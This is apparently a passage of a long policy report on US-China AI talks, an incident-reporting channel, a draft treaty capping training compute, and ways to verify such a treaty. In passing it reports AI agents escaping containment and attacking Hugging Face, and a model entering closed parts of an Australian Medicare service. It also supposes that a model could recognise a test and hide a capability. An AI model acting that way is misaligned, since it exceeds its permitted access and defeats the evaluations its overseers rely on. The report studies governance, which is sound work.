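Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that there was no commitment to slow development. China's public summary didn't list model testing or human authority as topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

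Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese readout in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, while Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The readout contains nothing else about AI and doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* reports that Trump also spoke against global rules for AI at the summit.

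A day later Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

If Beijing agrees with Bessent's account, the new understanding goes well beyond the 2024 one, because it also covers conventional weapons. But the evidence for it is one official's television interview, whereas both governments published the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Nobody has said what makes an action "major", so it's unclear whether a cyberattack or a swarm of drones would count. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on "minimum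 guardrails", but that phrase isn't in the Chinese readout or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, and it may describe the same conversation.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. By 17 November the governments had announced no date for it. A week later, the caption to an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it happened. Officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, they haven't published any result on testing. Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss it is in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

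### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A closer model is their 1971 agreement, which, unlike a hotline alone, specified what to report. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

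A working AI channel would need roughly these steps:

1. A developer discovers that its system has done something serious that nobody authorised, such as breaking into computers abroad.
2. The developer tells its own government.
3. An official decides whether the incident passes an agreed threshold, and contacts a named counterpart within an agreed time.
4. The notice gives the time, the systems involved, the likely cause and what the developer is doing to stop it.
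5. The other government compares the notice with its own evidence before deciding how to respond.

The two governments have publicly settled very little of this so far. Bessent said either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found no details on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has called for the two sides to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a country that doesn't report. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and the details would have to wait until November, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November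 AI dialogue").

The July attack shows why such a channel could be valuable. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, investigators in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company's systems, and might well have suspected the US government. A quick message from Washington, backed by records, could have stopped China from retaliating.

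How much a message helps depends on whether an attacker would send the same one. Suppose that investigators think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is an accident. They expect a government to report 90% of real accidents, and to disguise 20% of deliberate attacks with a false report. After a notice arrives, the chance of an accident is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

or 66%. If attackers would send a false report 90% of the time, the notice tells the investigators nothing, and the figure stays at 30%. Notices therefore need to include evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed logs, and companies and intelligence agencies will be reluctant to hand those to a rival.

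With the original figures, if no notice arrives, the chance of an accident falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05

or 5%. Once a country expects to hear about accidents, silence looks like guilt. A channel that people trust but that often misses accidents could therefore make a crisis worse.

It would miss some, because Washington can't report what a company hasn't told it. In June one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A three-month delay in telling Beijing about a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry would be far more dangerous.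 Even California's law gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents, and a government that thought it was under attack would probably act sooner than that.

Downloadable models cause another problem. Bessent complained in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model on his own computers to carry out an attack, Beijing may not know about it, and may not consider it an incident involving one of its models.

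Communication channels also depend on governments answering calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He worries that one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack.

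A channel for reporting incidents wouldn't limit development, even if it worked perfectly. A company could report that its agents had escaped and start a larger training run the next day. And if the escaped system were a superintelligence, even a promptly notified government might learn of it too late to respond.

### A first step or a substitute?

Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI talks mattered more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. It is unclear whether the talks will lead to limits on AI.

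Yuyuan Tantian argues that they could, because people need a record of reported cases to understand how the risks develop and so control them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to the account that his state could try cooperating with China first, since the federal government may move slowly. Abiri wants the next round of talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be an advance, because a duty to test can stop a release, while a duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong. Kyle Chan is more cautious. According to EconoTimes, he would start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and he thinks distrust could delay even those.

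The channel could become an excuse for not setting limits. Both presidents can now point to an achievement on AI safety, and a legislator who asks for limits may hear that the two governments are already dealing with the problem. Kratsios has in effect promised that the dialogue won't grow into anything stronger.

Cold War history offers the optimists some support, though it suggests only that a channel is compatible with limits, not that it produces them. The hotline came less than two months before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and the 1971 agreement came eight months before the first limits on long-range missiles. But American and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over tests since 1958 and over missiles since 1969, so talks about limits were already well advanced when the two countries agreed on the communication measures. Washington and Beijing have announced no such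 talks on AI.

A broad slowdown wasn't under consideration in September because neither president wanted one. Trump had just said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed pacing as fearmongering. Neither country had a domestic limit it could offer the other in exchange.

By November the conditions for a slowdown had, if anything, got worse. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on renting chips three days before the leaders met. Analysts told CNA that these restrictions would test the two countries' improved relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The incident channel was easier to accept than a slowdown because it didn't require either side to give up chips or delay models.

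## How a binding international agreement would work

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a treaty to limit AI development, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains fifteen articles and explains the reasoning behind each. It sets out in legal detail the kind of moratorium that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Companies could keep running their existing models, but nobody could train more capable general-purpose ones, perhaps for decades.

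Critics of a ban doubt that anyone can define superintelligence well enough to prohibit it. The draft defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is no easier to test for than other definitions. But enforcement would depend very little on the definition, because anyone who exceeds the draft's numerical limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would mostly have to measure computing power.

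### Who joins and who decides

Scher and colleagues think that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, with the United States and China in charge. The two would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections, and in an emergency it could change the limits immediately for thirty days. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

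Other countries would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, but any amendment that Washington and Beijing agreed on would take effect without the other countries' consent. This would let the treaty keep up with the technology, though it's hard to imagine India or France accepting this rule without a seat on the Council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement.

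They admit that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI. Beijing might like that, for the same reason that a fixed ceiling on training compute would suit it better than equal growth rates. Many Americans would dislike losing the lead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, warns that AI regulations, particularly ones that China proposes, would probably disadvantage the United States more. That is a fair objection about the lead, but a weaker one about trust, because the draft assumes that both sides will try to cheat.

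An American president would also need support at home. A formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman also points out, about another proposal, that private companies own the laboratories and data centres.

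### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the total in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
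| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

During a run in the middle band, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

These limits are very low. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 120 times as many operations as the ban allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, partly because anyone can already download many of them and no government could recall the copies.

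Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system or can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They point out that governments have previously agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Still, the draft would stop companies from training a replacement for any of today's leading models, so it would forbid a great deal of harmless work to be sure of stopping dangerous work.

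The draft limits how people train models much more tightly than how they use them, which has recently become a problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they didn't think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that it now can. Scher and colleagues had warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive monitoring. A government that took up the draft today would probably have to write those controls first.

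### Registering and gathering the chips

The draft measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

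Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Factories would have to let inspectors track every new AI chip or stop making AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists only this one as requiring owners to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

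The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. Under a timetable in the draft's appendix, governments would register clusters of 100 chips around day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A government acting in good faith would probably miss the deadline, and the other side would have to guess whether it was slow or cheating. The draft also mentions an alternative with separate deadlines for clusters of different sizes, which would be easier to meet.

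### Restricting research

A limit on training compute wouldn't last on its own. According to an estimate that the draft relies on, the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's runs of 10²⁶ after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and a single discovery could shorten that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress.

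The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

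This is the hardest part of the draft to defend, and its drafters say they aren't excited about it. American law offers an uncertain precedent. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. An AI version of the rule would cover far more people, many of whom publish for a living.

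Scientists sometimes restrain themselves. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to carry out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they lifted many of the restrictions within a few years as they learned more, and they weren't giving up the main purpose of their field. Cutting off funding and publication would probably slow AI research a lot, because most researchers want a salary and a reputation, but it wouldn't stop a small group with a good idea.

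### Countries that stay outside

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Only members could own large clusters. A non-member could still rent computing from a data centre in a member country, where inspectors would monitor how it used the computing, although members could ban such rentals too.

Most governments would have a good reason to sign, since very few could make advanced chips without help. But a country that objected to a treaty written by two others would lose access to ordinary AI hardware. That is a small injustice if superintelligence really could kill everyone, but a government that doubts the danger would see the arrangement as a cartel.

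### Enforcement, and the risk of war

The draft describes roughly these steps:

1. A member that suspects another asks for an explanation. The other has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer.
2. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The limit is 20 such inspections per country per year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
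4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not occupy territory permanently. Other members agree not to retaliate.

Steps 2 and 3 have a serious flaw. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. If Washington suspected a covert project near Chengdu and Beijing blocked the inspection, Washington could only act alone or do nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft otherwise imitates here, has a better rule. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The draft could take away the suspected country's vote, though each of the two countries would then have to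 accept inspections it didn't want.

The obvious objection to step 4 is that it could start a war. Scher and colleagues list earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes by force, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These examples suggest that threats against a small country would be credible, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about what either great power would do to the other. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to armed attacks, and lawyers disagree about whether that right ever covers striking first.

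Even without a treaty, a country that feared its rival's AI might attempt the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, and there would be no agreed line between a dangerous project and an ordinary one. The treaty would provide that line, along with inspectors and several days for a suspected country to explain itself. It would probably make war between the United States and China less likely if its inspection rule were fixed. But it would make an attack on a defiant smaller country more likely, because the attacker would have a legal excuse and a promise that others wouldn't retaliate.

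### Who controls the enforcers

An organisation that monitors nearly every large data centre in the world could become dangerous. The draft would allow chips that the Council can switch off remotely if it can't confirm their owner is complying. Because the Council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China could use this power alone, but they could use it together against a third country.

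Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is convincing for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. The draft still has a weak point, because it allows inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. Companies would therefore face stricter checks than armies and intelligence agencies, which could do the most harm with a covert project.

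Many people also worry that officials would end up inspecting home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. So for now, officials can leave ordinary computers alone. But if training methods kept getting three times as efficient every year, a run at that 0.1% scale would match today's frontier models in a little over six years. The privacy of people's computers would then depend on how well the treaty restricted research into more efficient training.

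### Leaving the agreement

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or send them to places the Council approved. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take Protective Actions.

A country that left the agreement to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. The United States or China could ignore the exit rules even more easily. Either could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days using a data centre with 100,000 H100s. One such run wouldn't produce a superintelligence, since larger runs haven't, but several months of them combined with new research might.

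Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving that their draft leaves out. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would give a country more to lose by leaving, but military leaders would strongly object, because a hostile government could use the switches during a dispute over Taiwan.

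A notice period at least gives other countries time to react. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. The other naval powers used the time to prepare for a new arms race.

### Ending the halt

The draft has no expiry date. The proposal suggests that members could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and there was a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The Council would hold a review conference every three years.

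A temporary halt could easily become permanent under these rules. Ending it requires consensus, so either country could keep it in place forever, and the conditions are vague enough that someone could always say they hadn't been met. Members of the NPT, for example, first agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. Few people regret that, because nobody was hoping for nuclear weapons to spread, but many people do hope for the cures that superintelligence might bring.

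An expiry date would create the opposite problem, because either country could end the halt by refusing to renew it. The better rule depends on the size of the risk and how fast research reduces it. With the corrected death rate in Bostrom's formula, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 4.6 years, and a 50% risk that falls at the same rate justifies about 21 years. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues have in mind, therefore makes sense mainly for people who think disaster is likely or who also count future generations. For everyone else, a fixed term of about five years with a vote on renewal would be easier to justify.

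#### A sudden restart

Bostrom's worry about capabilities jumping after a pause is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that during a halt of T years the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of g each year, and training methods become a times as efficient. The largest possible training run at the end would be more powerful than the largest at the start by a factor of

J = (g × a)^T

If the stock doubles and efficiency triples every year, after five years J is 6⁵, or nearly 7,800. Countries that had stopped because they feared the next model would suddenly be able to build one several thousand times beyond it.

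The draft would reduce both numbers by letting the Council cap chip production at roughly what members need to replace old chips and expand modestly, and by restricting research, which would slow efficiency gains. If the stock grew by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, J would be about 4 after five years. Most of the benefit would come from the research restrictions, which would be the hardest part of the treaty for governments to enforce.

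If members ended the halt together, they could keep the inspectors and raise the limit gradually. Tripling it every year would take it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ in a little over four years. If the treaty collapsed during a crisis, nobody would manage the restart. Destroying the existing chips and the factories would make a collapse much less dangerous, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the useful services that run on those chips.

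### Milder designs

Several other proposals use the same machinery with higher limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training past a critical size. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would license large training runs and prohibit only the very largest. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits:

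| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

Either of the last two proposals would let a company with a licence train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. They would block far fewer products than the Scher draft, so a country would have less reason to leave the agreement. They would also allow models closer to the dangerous level, whatever that turns out to be.

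Miotti and Aguirre also limit the speed of a cluster. At Aguirre's maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, a developer would need almost four months of continuous training to reach 10²⁷ operations. Miotti's maximum is a tenth of that, so the same run would take more than three years. A speed limit gives other countries time to notice a violation before it is complete, whereas the 100,000-chip data centre could break the Scher limit within hours.

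#### Waiting for a dangerous capability

Governments could instead agree to stop when a model showed a dangerous ability, such as doing most of the work of an AI researcher. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly. But a test can find a dangerous ability only after a developer has trained the model, and a spy could then steal it from the developer's computers. The model might also recognise the test and hide the ability.

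An agreed speed limit on automated AI research, like Amodei's, could also lead to disputes. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so two hostile governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a company had broken the limit. A capability trigger or a speed limit would therefore work better alongside a limit on computing than as a replacement for one.

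#### Plan A

The best-developed alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project, which previously published the forecast *AI 2027*.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, describes one such agreement. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move those to data centres that both countries can audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate for everyone. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause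 at about the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment.

Plan A doesn't call for an earlier or longer halt because it expects the agreement to break down eventually. The limits on American and Russian nuclear missiles lasted for decades but ended in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted little more than two years. Hidden chips are another reason against a longer halt. If China concealed 1.5% of its computing, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A fifty-year halt would give China enough time, and better technology would let even smaller groups catch up.

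The choice between Plan A and the Scher draft depends largely on whether a treaty or a data centre is more likely to fail. Plan A requires people to build systems far closer to superintelligence than any that exist, and to contain them even if they are misaligned. In July OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents. Plan A's data centres would be much more secure than OpenAI's test, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. But many of these data centres would have to stay secure for years. The AI Futures Project itself takes seriously a much longer halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks it might even be better than Plan A.

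Plan A relies less on secrecy than the Scher draft does. It would try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but its main mechanism is an agreement that the countries let each other see all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this agreement the plan's "beating heart". Sharing research would help each side notice a dangerous project and would protect public debate. But it would also spread any breakthrough that made superintelligence cheap to build, and a government could then use that breakthrough in secret. Kokotajlo is open to tighter restrictions if governments want them and the harm to free speech can be limited.

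The plan is vague about who would decide. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no decision procedures. In reply, a defender of the plan accepts that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, while each could threaten to destroy the others' computing, but says this would still be much better than no agreement. That is probably true in calm times, but in a crisis the Scher draft's deadlines of hours and days would be more useful, if its Council could act at all.

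### What older treaties can teach

Nuclear, biological and environmental treaties each support part of the idea, but none of them is a close match.

An AI treaty could use the NPT's basic bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons may build reactors if they accept inspections, and the Scher draft would let members keep AI chips on the same terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras, so governments can get used to permanent monitoring of valuable equipment. An AI treaty would have less room for failure, though. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left, yet most people consider the treaty a success because so few other countries did the same. An AI treaty with four such failures would be useless if a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

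The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans work on biological weapons but allows other biological research, most of which is valuable. An AI treaty would have to make the same distinction, and biologists' experience suggests that medical research can continue under such a ban. However, the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. A vaccine laboratory has almost everything needed to make biological weapons, whereas frontier AI still needs thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories. This makes an AI treaty easier to enforce, but the advantage will disappear if dangerous models become cheap to train.

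The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. The restrictions encouraged reluctant governments to sign, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside an AI agreement could work the same way. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so a ban didn't threaten their whole business. Under the Scher draft, AI companies could still sell existing models and specialised systems, but investors have paid for the prospect of something much more powerful, and nobody has a safe substitute for that.

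### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their draft tomorrow. They sketch one possible route:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and developing ways to check compliance.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports every year on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
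3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test methods of monitoring chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for the effects of superintelligence on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence under continued supervision.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would cover a small part of stage 2. The two governments haven't promised to exchange annual reports or give notice of training runs, and they have skipped most of stage 1. The stages after stage 2 are also much harder. A government gives up little by sharing information, but accepting the limits in stage 3 means stopping its best companies, so progress on the early stages is weak evidence that the later ones will follow.

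Some of the work can begin without any agreement. Governments could find out where the chips in their own countries are, pay for research on chips that report their location or use, practise finding data centres in satellite pictures, and avoid building secret data centres themselves. Noahpinion's contributors also recommend speeding up verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. The chips are a good place to start because Scher and colleagues think that reliable built-in controls are still two to five years away. The Scher draft and Plan A both need a register of chips and a way to monitor them, so officials in Washington and Beijing could prepare these before deciding whether they want a halt or a slower pace.

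## How compliance could be checked, and where the checks fail

Before accepting a limit on AI, the American and Chinese governments would each want evidence that the other was keeping to it. They would need to know that declared data centres do only permitted work, that no undeclared ones exist, and that researchers have stopped any work the agreement forbids. Declared data centres are the easiest to check because inspectors know where they are. Secret data centres and research are much harder to detect, because a government may spend billions of dollars hiding them.

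In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for an opponent with expert hackers and physical access to the chips. They want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if leaders cared enough to let foreign inspectors into data centres. But most of the methods they review need years of development.

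### What a hidden cluster could do

How small a site inspectors have to find depends on how quickly it could break the limit:

time = operations / (chips × speed × utilisation)

The Scher draft sets a cap of 10²⁴ operations. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% of that speed does useful work, sixteen chips, the most that the draft would leave unregistered, would take about five years to reach the cap. Ten thousand hidden chips would take about three days.

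That speed is now too low. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second if it calculates with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses this speed with the same utilisation, which halves the times:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations, older speed | 10²⁴ operations, 8-bit speed | 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit speed |
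|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3.5 hours | 15 days |

The Scher draft's estimate of two years for 16 chips corresponds to 50% utilisation. Newer hardware also takes up less room. By Parshall's figures, one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips is slightly more powerful than 16 H100s, so a cluster at the limit may fit in a single server.

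Nobody would wait 250 years, of course, and even a few years can be too long. A developer wastes money on a slow run if a rival can start later, with better chips and methods, and finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow all three, which would raise T to about two years. An effective treaty would therefore give cheats more than five times as long to finish a run, but it would also give inspectors longer to find them.

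### Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate behind the Scher draft, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ operations buys

3³ = 27

times as much as it does today. To keep the same protection, negotiators would have to cut the 16-chip limit to less than one chip.

The threefold estimate applies if researchers may publish and test whatever they like. Rahman expects progress of 1.5-fold a year under a treaty that restricts research. Computing within the cap would then be 3.4 times as effective after three years, and the limit would have to fall to about five chips. After ten years, it would be 58 times as effective at the slower rate and 59,000 times as effective at the faster one, so chip inspections can't protect an agreement for long if the checks on research fail.

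### The main methods

The table lists what each method can do. Most of the readiness estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that governments make verification a high priority.

| Method | What it can detect | How to evade it | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to site | Chips that go missing | Smuggling, or using chips sold before tracking began | Under a year for a register | How many chips a country has, and where |
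| Satellite images | Large data centres and power plants | Small, buried or disguised sites | Available now | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Monitoring the power grid | Heavy, constant electricity use | Private generators, or a site inside a large factory | Many meters exist, but utilities must cooperate | Customers' electricity use |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | Using a site that nobody declared | One to two years | Layout and security of the data centre |
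| Re-running declared work | False records of what chips did | Leaving chips out of the records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and model parameters, if security fails |
| Power meters at declared sites | Training disguised as ordinary use | Making the training irregular | Tested only in simulations | When and how heavily the site works |
| Devices on or beside chips | A chip's location, or forbidden work | Stealing the device's secret key, or building in a back door | Two to five years | Possibly only a yes or no answer |
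| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites, purchases and recruitment | Strict secrecy | In use now | A country's sources, if it shares its evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything that staff know | Using few staff, or frightening them | Could start quickly | Whatever the witness knows |

A government that combined several of these checks would force a cheater to evade all of them. But re-running work, reading meters and counting chips all fail if the forbidden work happens in a building that inspectors don't know about.

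### Tracking chips, including those already sold

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips and each chip can carry a unique identifier. Inspectors would register chips at the factory, follow them through packaging and shipping, and check a random sample after installation. Cameras would then show whether anyone removed the chips.

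Other parts of the supply chain depend on even fewer companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Tracking new chips is therefore one of the more promising parts of verification.

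Chips already sold are a much bigger problem. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could trace many of these too, but about a million might remain untraced.

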